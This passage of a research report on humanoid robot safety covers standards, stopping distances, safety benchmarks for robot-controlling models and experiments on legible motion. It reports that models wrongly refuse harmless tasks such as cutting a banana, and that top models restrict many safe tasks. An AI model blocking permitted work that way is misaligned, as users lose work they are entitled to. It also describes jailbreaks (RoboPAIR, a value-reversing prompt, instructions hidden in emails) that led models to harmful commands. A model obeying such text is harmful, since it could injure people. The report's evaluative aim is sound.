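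Standards also require far more reliability than a typical prediction model provides. Prather and Keller explain that ISO 10218 requires typical high-risk safety functions to reach performance level d. This corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. If a hundred people pass the robot each hour and the model misreads one in a thousand, it makes one mistake every ten hours, which is 100,000 times the highest rate of dangerous failures that level d allows. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, since the robot may be facing the other way or the person may stop, but engineers would have to prove that almost all of them were.

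Intention recognition can help without this burden if the robot uses it only to become more cautious. A robot that expects someone to come closer can slow to 0.25 metres a second in advance, and it then needs only half a metre of separation. If the prediction is wrong, the robot loses some time. The ordinary separation limit applies whether or not the prediction is right. Experiments are needed to show how people respond to a robot that moves this way.

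### When stopping is not safe

The separation formula assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is. A fixed arm does so when its brakes lock, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance to stay upright. In a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid is not necessarily safe even with all its joints braked and its power off. Engineers generally have to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

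The average current humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres in a fall, it releases about 520 joules, roughly as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from five metres. It is also taller than the separation distance is long, so if it stops 1.09 metres from someone and then topples towards them without bending, it will hit them.

A safeguard can introduce a new hazard, as the American company Agility Robotics found with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. An early version had only a remote emergency stop, so the company added an external safety controller, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. But the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while Digit's category 1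 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop gently without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A controlled stop is better, but it only works while the robot can still control itself. If a motor fails or the battery cuts out, the robot may fall anyway. Agility kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers.

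In September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. When its sensors detect someone, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The "fear" in the title is a joke, but kneeling makes mechanical sense because it lowers the robot's centre of mass, widens its base and reduces the distance it could fall.

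Kneeling takes time, however. Suppose the robot in the standard example stops walking in 0.3 seconds as before but needs 1.5 seconds to kneel. A person walking towards it covers 2.56 metres before it reaches its safe state, so the required separation rises from 1.09 metres to about 3 metres. If the person comes round a corner two metres away, they will reach the robot before it has finished kneeling. Prather and Keller warn that movements of this kind, such as recoiling or shifting parts of the body to keep balance, may add hazards of their own. This is a problem because most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards.

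The evidence for Digit 5 so far is mainly the company's own description. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that the robot weighs 129 kilograms, nearly twice the average, and that customers can expect early access in the first half of 2027. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models had to work behind barriers. Even if Digit 5 had worked all those hours among people without a dangerous failure, that record would rule out only failure rates above about one in 22,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million hours would take about three million hours without such a failure.

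Prather and Keller argue that a failure rate per hour is not a good measure of a humanoid's balance, because such rates suit parts that break at random, whereas staying upright depends on what the robot is doing and on its surroundings. A robot with no broken part can still slip on a wet floor. They recommend a method used for self-driving vehicles, in which engineers look for situations that a system cannot handle even when everything in it works as designed. They also found no published standard test for a humanoid's balance.

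### Standards and law for balancing robots

According to the proposal for a new safety standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft at stage 30.20, when committee members begin to comment. Carole Franklin of A3, the American automation industry's trade association, said the aim is to publish it in about May 2028, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). If these dates hold, Digit 5 will go on sale before the standard is published.

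The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. The draft does not cover humanoids in homes, for which ISO refers readers to other standards, including ISO 13482 for personal care robots. According to Prather and Keller, ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimise the risk of overturning but does not address robots that balance themselves.

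In Europe, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It includes requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes machines that continue to learn. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or movement, and tell its operators what it is going to do and why in a way they can understand. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space.

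The limit on task and space resembles a safety filter, and engineers can test it in much the same way. The duty to communicate is closer to human-centred design and is harder to test. Digit 5 uses lights and sounds to signal that it is about to move, which may satisfy part of this duty. But a delivery driver entering the warehouse for the first time may not understand a signal that a trained operator would.

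### Failures outside the proof

The theorems about the consequence engine concern what the robot believes. If the kitchen robot never detects the child, it never believes she is in danger, and the theorem still holds even if she is scalded. This could not happen in the grid world, because the robot received a signal from the simulation whenever a human was at risk. Real sensors are less reliable. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser and an unlucky reflection can make a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fail in the same way. A filter that receives an incorrect distance can then approve an unsafe movement.

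Even rare failures of perception can leave people unprotected by a formally verified safety filter. Suppose family members cross a robot's path 30 times a day and the robot fails to notice them once in every 10,000 crossings. The family can then expect about one unprotected encounter a year, however carefully engineers have verified the filter. Digit 5 has a separate safety controller to trigger its response, but it relies on AI to detect people. Agility says developers should measure how often such models fail and keep monitoring them after deployment. Its account gives no figure for how often Digit 5 fails to detect someone.

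Errors in the specification can cause problems even when the robot perceives everything correctly and behaves exactly as proved. For instance, the separation formula has no term for the tea that spills when the robot brakes. In the standard example, the robot brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared, about a third of the acceleration of gravity, which would tilt the surface of the tea by nearly 20 degrees.

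Once someone has identified spilled tea as a hazard, engineers can calculate how preventing it affects the separation a robot needs, without waiting for anyone to be burnt. Suppose they limit braking to 1 metre per second squared to keep the tea in the mug. The robot then takes one second to stop from 1.0 metre per second, and the separation it needs rises from 1.09 metres to 2.56 metres, more than many kitchens allow. If it carries hot drinks at 0.25 metres per second, it can brake just as gently and needs only about 0.82 metres. A lower speed limit for carrying hot drinks is therefore a useful design rule.

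A robot can also check some of its assumptions while it works. If it measures the child's speed at two metres a second, it can replace the 1.6 in the formula and slow down sooner. It has no similar way to check that it has noticed everyone in the room. For the people it misses, protection has to come from features that work without perception, such as a lid on the mug, a light body or a soft surface. Prather and Keller count more than 160 humanoid models in their report and name only two makers, 1X and Clone, whose robots do not have a hard shell.

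## Benchmark tests of robots run by language and vision models

A safety filter can keep a robot half a metre from a child without any information about what is in the mug the robot is carrying. In a layered robot, the language and vision model at the top has to recognise that the mug holds hot tea and that the child might grab it. Researchers test and compare such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored on the same scale for every model. In the simpler benchmarks, a model classifies instructions as acceptable or unacceptable. In harder ones, it chooses what to do next or steers a simulated robot through a town.

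### From injury reports to questions

Google DeepMind has built a series of these tests under the name ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, which is partly based on hospital records, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. About 100 American emergency departments send a national surveillance system short accounts of injuries, such as a 19-year-old grabbing a hot flat iron. The team took 338,265 cases from 2023 and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate scenes set just before an injury, along with actions that would make it more or less likely. In one question, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and the students are about to change classes. The model under test has to judge two instructions, one to put up "Wet Floor" signs and one to leave without doing so.

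Many such questions are easy, so the team had a language model make some of them harder by adding a fact that should reverse the answer. For example, mowing across a steep, slippery slope is dangerous, but it is less dangerous if the mower has good traction and rollover protection.

Sermanet and colleagues built other questions from video frames of robots and people doing everyday tasks, nearly all of them harmless. A vision-language model proposed an edit that would introduce a danger, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the edit. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture and several instructions for each context. The contexts matter because picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

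The team acknowledges that a model can often answer these questions from the words alone, so they collected by hand a smaller set that can be answered only with the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

Models wrote almost all of the nearly three million instructions in the collection. People labelled 1,140 of them, and the published agreement rates measure how often models agree with those labels. The labels record whether an action is desirable, which depends on people's preferences as well as on whether it could injure them, so a model can improve its score by judging manners more accurately.

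### Writing and amending a constitution

A robot constitution is a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language that a robot's model must consult when judging an action. Asimov's Three Laws are a constitution written from general principles. Sermanet and colleagues instead started from specific cases. For each edited picture, the model also wrote rules that would have prevented the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A merging program then went through the rules one at a time, adding each to the constitution only if no existing rule covered it and it created no ethical conflict.

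Rules written for one scene tend to fail in another, so the team added a procedure for amending them. A language model invents a situation in which obeying the rule would turn out badly, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a set number of rounds. Asimov's First Law, read strictly, would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. Similarly, a household rule might forbid carrying hot drinks while a child is in the room. If a child ran in while the robot was already holding a mug, the amended rule would require the robot to set it down out of reach.

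The model receives an instruction along with the constitution, the camera image and a description of the situation, and must determine whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef receives an order to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro classed this as a violation, gave the fire hazard as its reason, cited the relevant rule and proposed turning the stove off first.

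The citation helps an engineer find a bad rule, but many mistakes come from how the model interprets the rules. In a live video test, the same model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it considered the egg a living thing. Deleting the rule about fragile items would prevent the banana error but leave crockery unprotected.

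### How much the rules add

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro and scored each one in two tests. In the ordinary test, the model checked instructions. In the hostile test, they told the model in the prompt that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. This imitates a robot whose main model has been corrupted. The figures below show how often the model's verdict matched the human label. Random guessing would match about half the time.

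| Constitution | Ordinary test | Hostile test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended twice | 83.0% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

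The headline result, 84.3 per cent, is an average of the two tests, and most of its advantage over having no constitution comes from the hostile test. In the ordinary test, the best constitution improved agreement by only 4.1 points. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the highest score among 339 candidates is partly due to luck, and with 1,140 labels, chance alone can move a score of this size by about two points in either direction. The model without a constitution was also at some disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was desirable.

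Amending the 32-rule constitution raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Before amendment, the model had done worse at ordinary checking with those rules than with none. Amending Asimov's laws lowered their score. The procedure seems to improve rules that were too specific but make already general rules less clear, so the amended rules have to be tested.

The best constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues encourage people to review a constitution before a robot uses it, but few families would read one this long, and the model would take longer to process it at every check. A 12,545-character version scored 82.3 per cent and seems the better choice.

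An agreement rate does not translate directly into an accident rate. Suppose a home robot checks 100 instructions a day, one in a thousand is dangerous, and the model misjudges 12.3 per cent of both dangerous and harmless instructions. The robot would carry out a dangerous instruction about once every 81 days and wrongly block about 12 harmless ones every day. Everyday instructions are mostly easier than the benchmark's, so both rates are probably too high. Still, the owner would notice the false alarms long before the robot first carried out a dangerous instruction, and might well switch the checking off.

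Agreement of 83.6 per cent without any constitution is good evidence that a model's verdicts respond to ethically relevant differences, which counts against the claim that foundation models are "ethically agnostic". But the hostile test reversed most of those verdicts with a few sentences of text, so this sensitivity was easy to override, at least in a model that is now several generations old.

### From judging to intervening

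ASIMOV-2.0 added scenes that change from safe to unsafe over time. According to *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, it turns injury narratives and operating limits into realistic images and videos of these scenes. It then tests whether a model perceives the risk, reasons about it and triggers an intervention. Its developers also trained models to reason about the limits of a particular robot body, which they state in the model's instructions.

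Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example from the Gemini Robotics 1.5 period in which the model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last possible moment for intervention at 3.5 seconds into the video. When to intervene is a better question than whether outlets are dangerous, but the right answer depends on who intervenes. A robot that is two metres away, moves at one metre a second and needs two seconds to process what it sees would have to begin four seconds before the child touches the outlet. The video alone doesn't give the model the robot's distance, speed or processing time.

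In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the embodied reasoning model as a supervisor. The model has to refuse unsafe calls to the tools that move the robot, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a separate safety technical report.

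Hansen and Xu report that the accompanying model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, on two other tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting people nearby. They also report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results, and the announcement does not give the number of trials, the distance at which the robot stopped or how often it failed to stop.

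Parada describes stopping when someone comes too close as a key requirement of the standards for collaborative robots, but those standards also require a demonstrated failure rate. Google DeepMind states that the earlier system's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for the new system, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A humanoid working beside people is such a setting, so the ability to stop is best understood as an extra layer over a conventional safety system.

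Some of the model's published scores measure skills that safety depends on. It correctly identified how far a task had progressed, on a five-level scale, 57.4 per cent of the time. Its estimates of the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A robot that pours 50 millilitres a second and stops that long after the cup is full would spill about 48 millilitres of hot coffee.

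### Naming a hazard and handling it

A second group of benchmarks scores an agent's plans or actions. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), SafeAgentBench gave nine agents hazardous household tasks in a simulated home to test whether they would act when they shouldn't. IS-Bench also uses daily household tasks but focuses on risks that arise during the work. For instance, an agent may be right to heat soup but leave the hob on afterwards.

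Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that a choice between accepting and refusing leaves out most of what a robot has to decide. Of the 1,632 tasks in their benchmark, 1,092 show the model a single picture and 540 show it a sequence of two to eight frames from a task in progress. For a single picture, the model has to choose among going ahead, going ahead with precautions, asking a question, and refusing. For a sequence, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person.

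Scoring has three steps, and an answer counts as a complete decision only if it passes all of them. The model must choose the right kind of response, then correctly explain the hazard, and then propose a suitable next action, with a question or precautions where needed. The table gives results on the 540 sequences for some of the 16 models that Cui and colleagues compared. "Went ahead wrongly" is the share of cases requiring refusal, a question, precautions or a person's help in which the model simply carried on.

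| Model | Right kind of response | Hazard also explained | Complete decision | Went ahead wrongly | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.0% | 58.1% | 52.8% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.6% | 40.4% | 26.9% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 24.3% | 11.1% | 7.8% | 37.0% | 35.1% |

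Claude Opus 5.5 also had the best score on single pictures, at 56.1 per cent. The last model in the table was built for robots, and it did far worse than the general-purpose models at the top. On the sequences, it chose the right response less often than a model that always answered "go ahead with precautions", which would be right 30 per cent of the time.

The gap between recognising a hazard and dealing with it is clearest in the 162 sequences that called for precautions. The published rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right kind of response in 112 of them, correctly explained the hazard in 104 of those, and proposed an adequate action with adequate precautions in only 83, about half of the 162. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 114 sequences and proposed an adequate action with adequate precautions in 78.

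These figures probably overstate the models' performance, because an answer passes the check on precautions if it includes at least half of those in the reference answer. If the reference precautions for the tea robot are to put a lid on the mug and keep it away from the child, an answer that mentions only the lid can pass, even though the omitted precaution may be the important one.

The strongest models mostly err by being too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 never simply carried out a harmful request, but it restricted 24 of the 57 sequences in which the robot could safely have continued. It also handed 22 per cent of recoverable failures to a person. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by contrast, tried to recover by itself in 85 per cent of the cases that needed a person.

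Some of the score has little to do with perception. GPT-5.6 Sol made complete decisions in 50.3 per cent of the single-picture tasks, and in 32.3 per cent when the pictures were removed. Plainly malicious requests are easy to recognise from the words, much as in ASIMOV. Results on sequences depended more on what the model could see. Its score there fell from 57.4 to 43.1 per cent without the earlier frames, and almost as far when those frames were shuffled.

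Models also made most of the test. GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios, a video generator rendered them and GPT-5 graded the explanations. Human experts reviewed the reference answers. Three others labelled 320 examples without seeing those answers, and their majority vote matched the reference choice of response in more than 90 per cent of cases. This suggests that the questions have reasonably clear answers and that the best models, at about 73 per cent, remain well short of people. Claude Opus 5.5 had no part in making or grading the test, which makes its first place more credible.

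### When the world does not wait

None of the tests described so far limits how long the model can take. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Eight models each steered a simulated robot along 36 routes through five city maps, among pedestrians, vehicles, spilled oil and traffic signals. The models chose from 16 actions, such as moving two metres ahead, turning or waiting. A trip counted as safe only if the robot arrived without a collision, contact with a hazard or a traffic violation.

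Xu and colleagues ran the most crowded version with a simulated town that either paused while the model decided or kept moving. They repeated the runs in the moving town with the models set to reason for longer.

| Condition | Arrived | Arrived safely | Collisions while moving | Collisions while deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town pauses | 91.3% | 19.8% | 3.3 per trip | 0 |
| Town keeps moving | 94.1% | 0.7% | 6.4 per trip | 34.3 per trip |
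| Town keeps moving, longer reasoning | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.9 per trip | 56.1 per trip |

In the moving town, the models completed almost every trip, but only two of 288 trips were safe. Total collisions rose more than twelvefold. Longer reasoning slightly improved the models' actions but made the trips more dangerous. Claude Fable, for example, advanced 1.88 metres per decision instead of 1.69 when it reasoned for longer, but its average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Even in 5.8 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers more than nine metres, so by the time the robot moves, the street may look very different from the picture the model used to make its decision.

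The ranking of the models also changed. Inkling had the fewest collisions when the simulated town paused, and Claude Fable had the fewest when it did not. Grok had relatively few collisions with pausing and the most without it. Scores from a paused simulation could therefore lead a buyer to choose a poor model for a robot.

The total of 41 collisions per trip may be higher than it would be on a real pavement. Most of them happened while the robot was waiting for its model to decide, and real pedestrians usually walk round a stationary machine. The true number would depend on how people respond to a robot that stops for six seconds in the middle of a pavement. Collisions while the robot was moving nearly doubled, and these are harder to discount. Xu and colleagues also told the models which version they were in and encouraged shorter moves in the moving town, so the two conditions differ in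 more than timing.

RT-Safe tests the models without the fast controller or safety filter that a well-designed robot would have underneath. Its results therefore strongly support including that layer, but they are a poor estimate of how a complete robot would perform.

### Guardrails and safety training

One remedy is a guardrail, a separate model that checks a plan before the robot carries it out. *EMBGuard* (2026) proposes guardrails designed to detect physical hazards. To judge a guardrail, a tester has to know both how many dangerous plans it stops and how many useful ones it lets through, because a guardrail that blocks every plan stops all the dangerous ones but leaves the robot unable to do anything.

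Cui and colleagues also tested HomeGuard-8B, another such model, which its developers built to identify risks in household tasks. It restricted 63 per cent of the safe tasks when shown single pictures, but only 7 per cent when shown sequences. On sequences, however, it went ahead in 49 per cent of the cases that called for refusing, asking a question, taking precautions or involving a person. The model had to make the decisions itself in these tests, and it might do better at its intended job of checking another model's plan.

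Another remedy is to train the robot's own model on examples of safe decisions. Cui and colleagues produced 40,000 examples and trained two small models on them. The larger one, with about four billion parameters, improved from 37.3 to 52.2 per cent on single pictures and from 13.1 to 27.4 per cent on sequences. After training, it never carried on as normal in a sequence that called for intervention. But it also restricted 41 of the 57 safe sequences, up from 27, and handed over 56 per cent of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7 per cent. The overall score does not show this added caution, which an owner would soon notice.

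Training by trial and error in a moving simulation worked better, improving both safety and usefulness. Xu and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the trips of an expert program that could see the pedestrians' exact speeds, and then on the model's own trips. They tested it on 16 tasks on new maps, running each task twice with a fixed delay of three seconds before each action. Before training, the model reached its destination in 25 per cent of trips and had 17.8 collisions per 100 metres. After training, it reached its destination in 87.5 per cent of trips and had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres. This was apparently because it took longer and better-chosen steps, and so spent less time standing in people's way. Its collision rate was still far too high for use on city pavements.

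### Malicious commands and unequal treatment

People may also try to make a robot do harm. In an earlier experiment, RoboPAIR, attackers used carefully worded prompts to get robots' models to produce dangerous commands. Sermanet and colleagues took seven of these driving commands, including one to hit a pedestrian, and had a second copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro check them. Without a constitution, the second copy judged five of the seven correctly. It judged all seven correctly when the prompt also asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. With one amended constitution of 24 rules, it judged all seven correctly without either addition to the prompt. This result is encouraging, but with only seven commands tested, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 35 per cent.

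A checker also needs information that the attacker does not control. Sermanet and colleagues left out RoboPAIR's text-only scenarios because no constitution can help a robot detect a bomb that the user describes as a cake. Similarly, a visitor could tell the tea robot that a steaming mug contains cold water. A temperature sensor in the gripper would be more useful here than adding many more rules.

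Newer models still have this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ArmedAgent, a set of 36 tasks for coding agents that control a robot arm. Some tasks involve malicious users, others involve users who are unaware of the danger, and others hide the harmful instruction in an email or another digital source. GPT-6 Astra produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks that the testers tried on a physical arm. They ran each task only once, but a model that produced harmful outcomes less than 55 per cent of the time on tasks like these would be unlikely to do so in all five. The same model almost never went ahead with a harmful request in EmbodiSafety. The two tests use different tasks, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it is a reason to doubt that a model that refuses in a questionnaire will also refuse when it controls an arm.

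A robot can also be safe for some people but not for others. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked language models to make decisions a robot might face, such as whom to trust, how close to come and whom to rescue. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". Some also accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid, which would strand a wheelchair user even if the robot hit no one.

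Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently, and the newer benchmarks do not show whether the findings still hold. Cui and colleagues varied the robot's body, the viewpoint, the surroundings and the type of risk in their generated scenes, but not the race or disability of the people. A fair retest would change only the description of the person in each scene and count how often the robot's decision changed.

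### Contact and human reactions

None of these benchmarks measures injury. In EmbodiSafety, the model writes what the robot should do, but no robot carries it out. An answer such as "grip the mug more firmly" may be correct in principle, but a robot following it could still crush a paper cup. RT-Safe simulates movement and contact, but it counts collisions by what the robot hit, not how hard, so brushing someone's sleeve and knocking them over would each count as one collision.

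The tests are equally limited in how they represent people. In a prepared sequence of pictures, the child does the same thing whatever the model answers, so a model that advises "warn the child and continue slowly" gets the same mark whether a real child would back away or come closer to see who was talking.

Researchers could begin to test whether the scores predict harm by running several models in the same robot, in a kitchen with cold water in the mugs and a moving dummy in place of the child. If the models with higher benchmark scores also spilled less water on the dummy, the scores would be somewhat useful as a proxy for scalds. The dummy would have to move like a child, and programming it to do that requires first watching how people behave around robots.

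## Experiments with people on robot motion and the reading of intentions

People who share a kitchen, workbench or corridor with a robot must keep guessing what it will do next, and a robot that adapts to people must make the same kind of guess about them. Researchers have tested both kinds of guessing with real people and, mostly, real robots. Because they must not let the robot hurt anyone, they measure proxies for injury: how soon people work out what the robot is doing, how far apart the person and robot stay, how smoothly people move and how safe they feel.

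### Paths that give the goal away early

Suppose two mugs stand close together and the robot reaches for the one on the right. Most people who knew the goal would expect a straight path, but the start of that path looks much like a reach for the other mug. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, even if the path is longer.

To plan such motion, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. For each possible goal, the observer considers how much of a detour the movement so far would be if the robot were heading there. The bigger the detour, the less likely the goal:

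$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\, e^{-(C + V_G(Q) - V_G(S))}$$

Here $P(G)$ is how likely goal $G$ seemed before the robot moved, $C$ is the cost of the path so far, and $V_G(Q)$ and $V_G(S)$ are the lowest costs of reaching $G$ from the hand's current position and from its starting point. The expression in brackets is the cost of the detour.

Suppose two mugs stand 20 centimetres apart, 60 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, and each centimetre of path adds a penalty of 1. When the hand has moved 15 centimetres forward along the straight path to the right-hand mug, the observer gives that mug a 75 per cent chance of being the goal. If the hand has instead swung out by then to be directly in front of the mug, the chance is 99 per cent, and the complete path is only 2.2 centimetres longer than the straight one. The planner looks for the path with the highest average probability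 for the true goal, counting early moments more heavily. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses this measure.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online for their first experiment. Some of them watched slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects, and stopped the video as soon as they knew which. The legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewards early correct answers, and the straight ones averaged 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference is real but small, and the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. One reason may be that people disagree about what an efficient robot would do. The researchers asked five local people how they expected the two-armed robot to reach for the object and got five different answers.

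Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, the dot took seven paths that ranged from straight to extremely curved. Scores rose as the paths became more curved, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate curve, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

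Dragan and Srinivasa's mathematical work gave a more worrying result for safety. When they added an obstacle to the scene, their planner for legible motion moved the path much closer to it than an ordinary planner would, because this made the goal clearer. If a child is standing to the right of the counter, a robot that swings its hand to the right to show which mug it will take also swings it towards her. Such a planner therefore needs a separate limit on how close the robot may come to people, such as a safety filter.

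### Making tea with a robot arm

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders alongside a two-armed robot, rather than only guess its goal from a video. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional". Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and the team generated several such paths and chose the most misleading. All the movements took the same amount of time.

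When two cups stood close together, participants identified the correct cup 33 per cent sooner with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference between the two types of motion.

Some participants who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check, so most of the time saved was lost and total task time was not significantly shorter with legible motion. This is arguably good for safety, since people who keep checking can still catch a mistake. The result also means that people can understand a robot's motion better without finishing the task faster.

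Participants rated the two kinds of motion equally safe. Even with the functional motion, which was erratic, they complained mainly that coordinating with the robot was hard. Some leaned back, but most kept working while the arm was moving. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory made participants trust the robot too much. If so, the participants' calm is poor evidence that the robot was safe. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists earlier studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. The same caution applies to those studies, because participants in a laboratory have good reason to believe that somebody has already made the robot safe.

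Participants' descriptions of the robot were also unreliable. They tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, although it was less direct than the predictable motion. When 16 other people only watched videos and did not have to guess which cup the robot was reaching for, about 70 per cent of their choices favoured the predictable motion. People who find a robot easy to work with seem to conclude afterwards that it moved naturally, so designers who want to know whether a movement will startle people should ask them before they have worked with the robot.

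### Planning around a co-worker

In the tea experiment, the robot ignored what the person was doing. With human-aware motion planning, the robot adapts by planning its path around the space a person is using or is about to use. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had participants carry out a shared task at close quarters with two versions of a robot. One planned its movements around the person, and the other always took the shortest path.

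| Measure | Change with the adaptive robot |
|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% less |
| Time when both were moving | 19.9% more |
| Person's idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot's idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% more |

In questionnaires, participants also said they felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

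Safety and productivity both seem to improve here, which is striking because improving one often reduces the other. A robot that takes the shortest path gets in the person's way, and one of them has to wait. If it takes a longer path around the person, both can keep working.

Of the two measures most relevant to injury, however, the greater distance should make contact less likely, while the increase in simultaneous movement gives it more opportunities to happen. If a collision can occur only while both are moving, each second of shared movement would have to become about a sixth less risky to cancel out the 19.9 per cent increase. The extra distance may well achieve that, but if the typical gap grew from 50 to 58 centimetres while the closest passes stayed the same, the risk of contact might hardly change. The most important measure is how often the gap fell below the distance the robot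 needed to stop, as given by the separation formula in the factory standards.

A robot that takes the shortest path regardless of people is a weak baseline. Adding a third robot that always kept to its own side of the table, without predicting anything, would have shown how much of the benefit comes from adapting to the person and how much from staying out of the way.

### Passing in a hallway

A person and a robot have much less time to infer each other's intentions when they approach each other in a corridor than when they share a bench. The CASPER architecture took 42 seconds to recognise that somebody was making breakfast, whereas two people walking towards each other decide which side to pass on in a second or two.

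For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) built a hallway two metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory at the University of Michigan. Forty-five people walked up and down it, placing stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot approached them head-on. Each participant encountered five versions of the robot, six times each. One signalled its destination through its motion, the classic form of legibility. Another signalled the side on which it would pass, which the researchers had picked at random. A third inferred from the person's movement which side they preferred, using the same kind of formula as above, and signalled that it would take the other. A fourth, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was beginning to emerge from both their movements. The last only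 avoided collisions.

The table gives people's ratings on nine-point scales and two measures from the recorded movements. An encounter counts as settled once the two would pass with at least 80 centimetres between their centres if both carried on.

| What the robot signalled | Competence | Discomfort | Settled before closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging passing side (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
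| Side the person was less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
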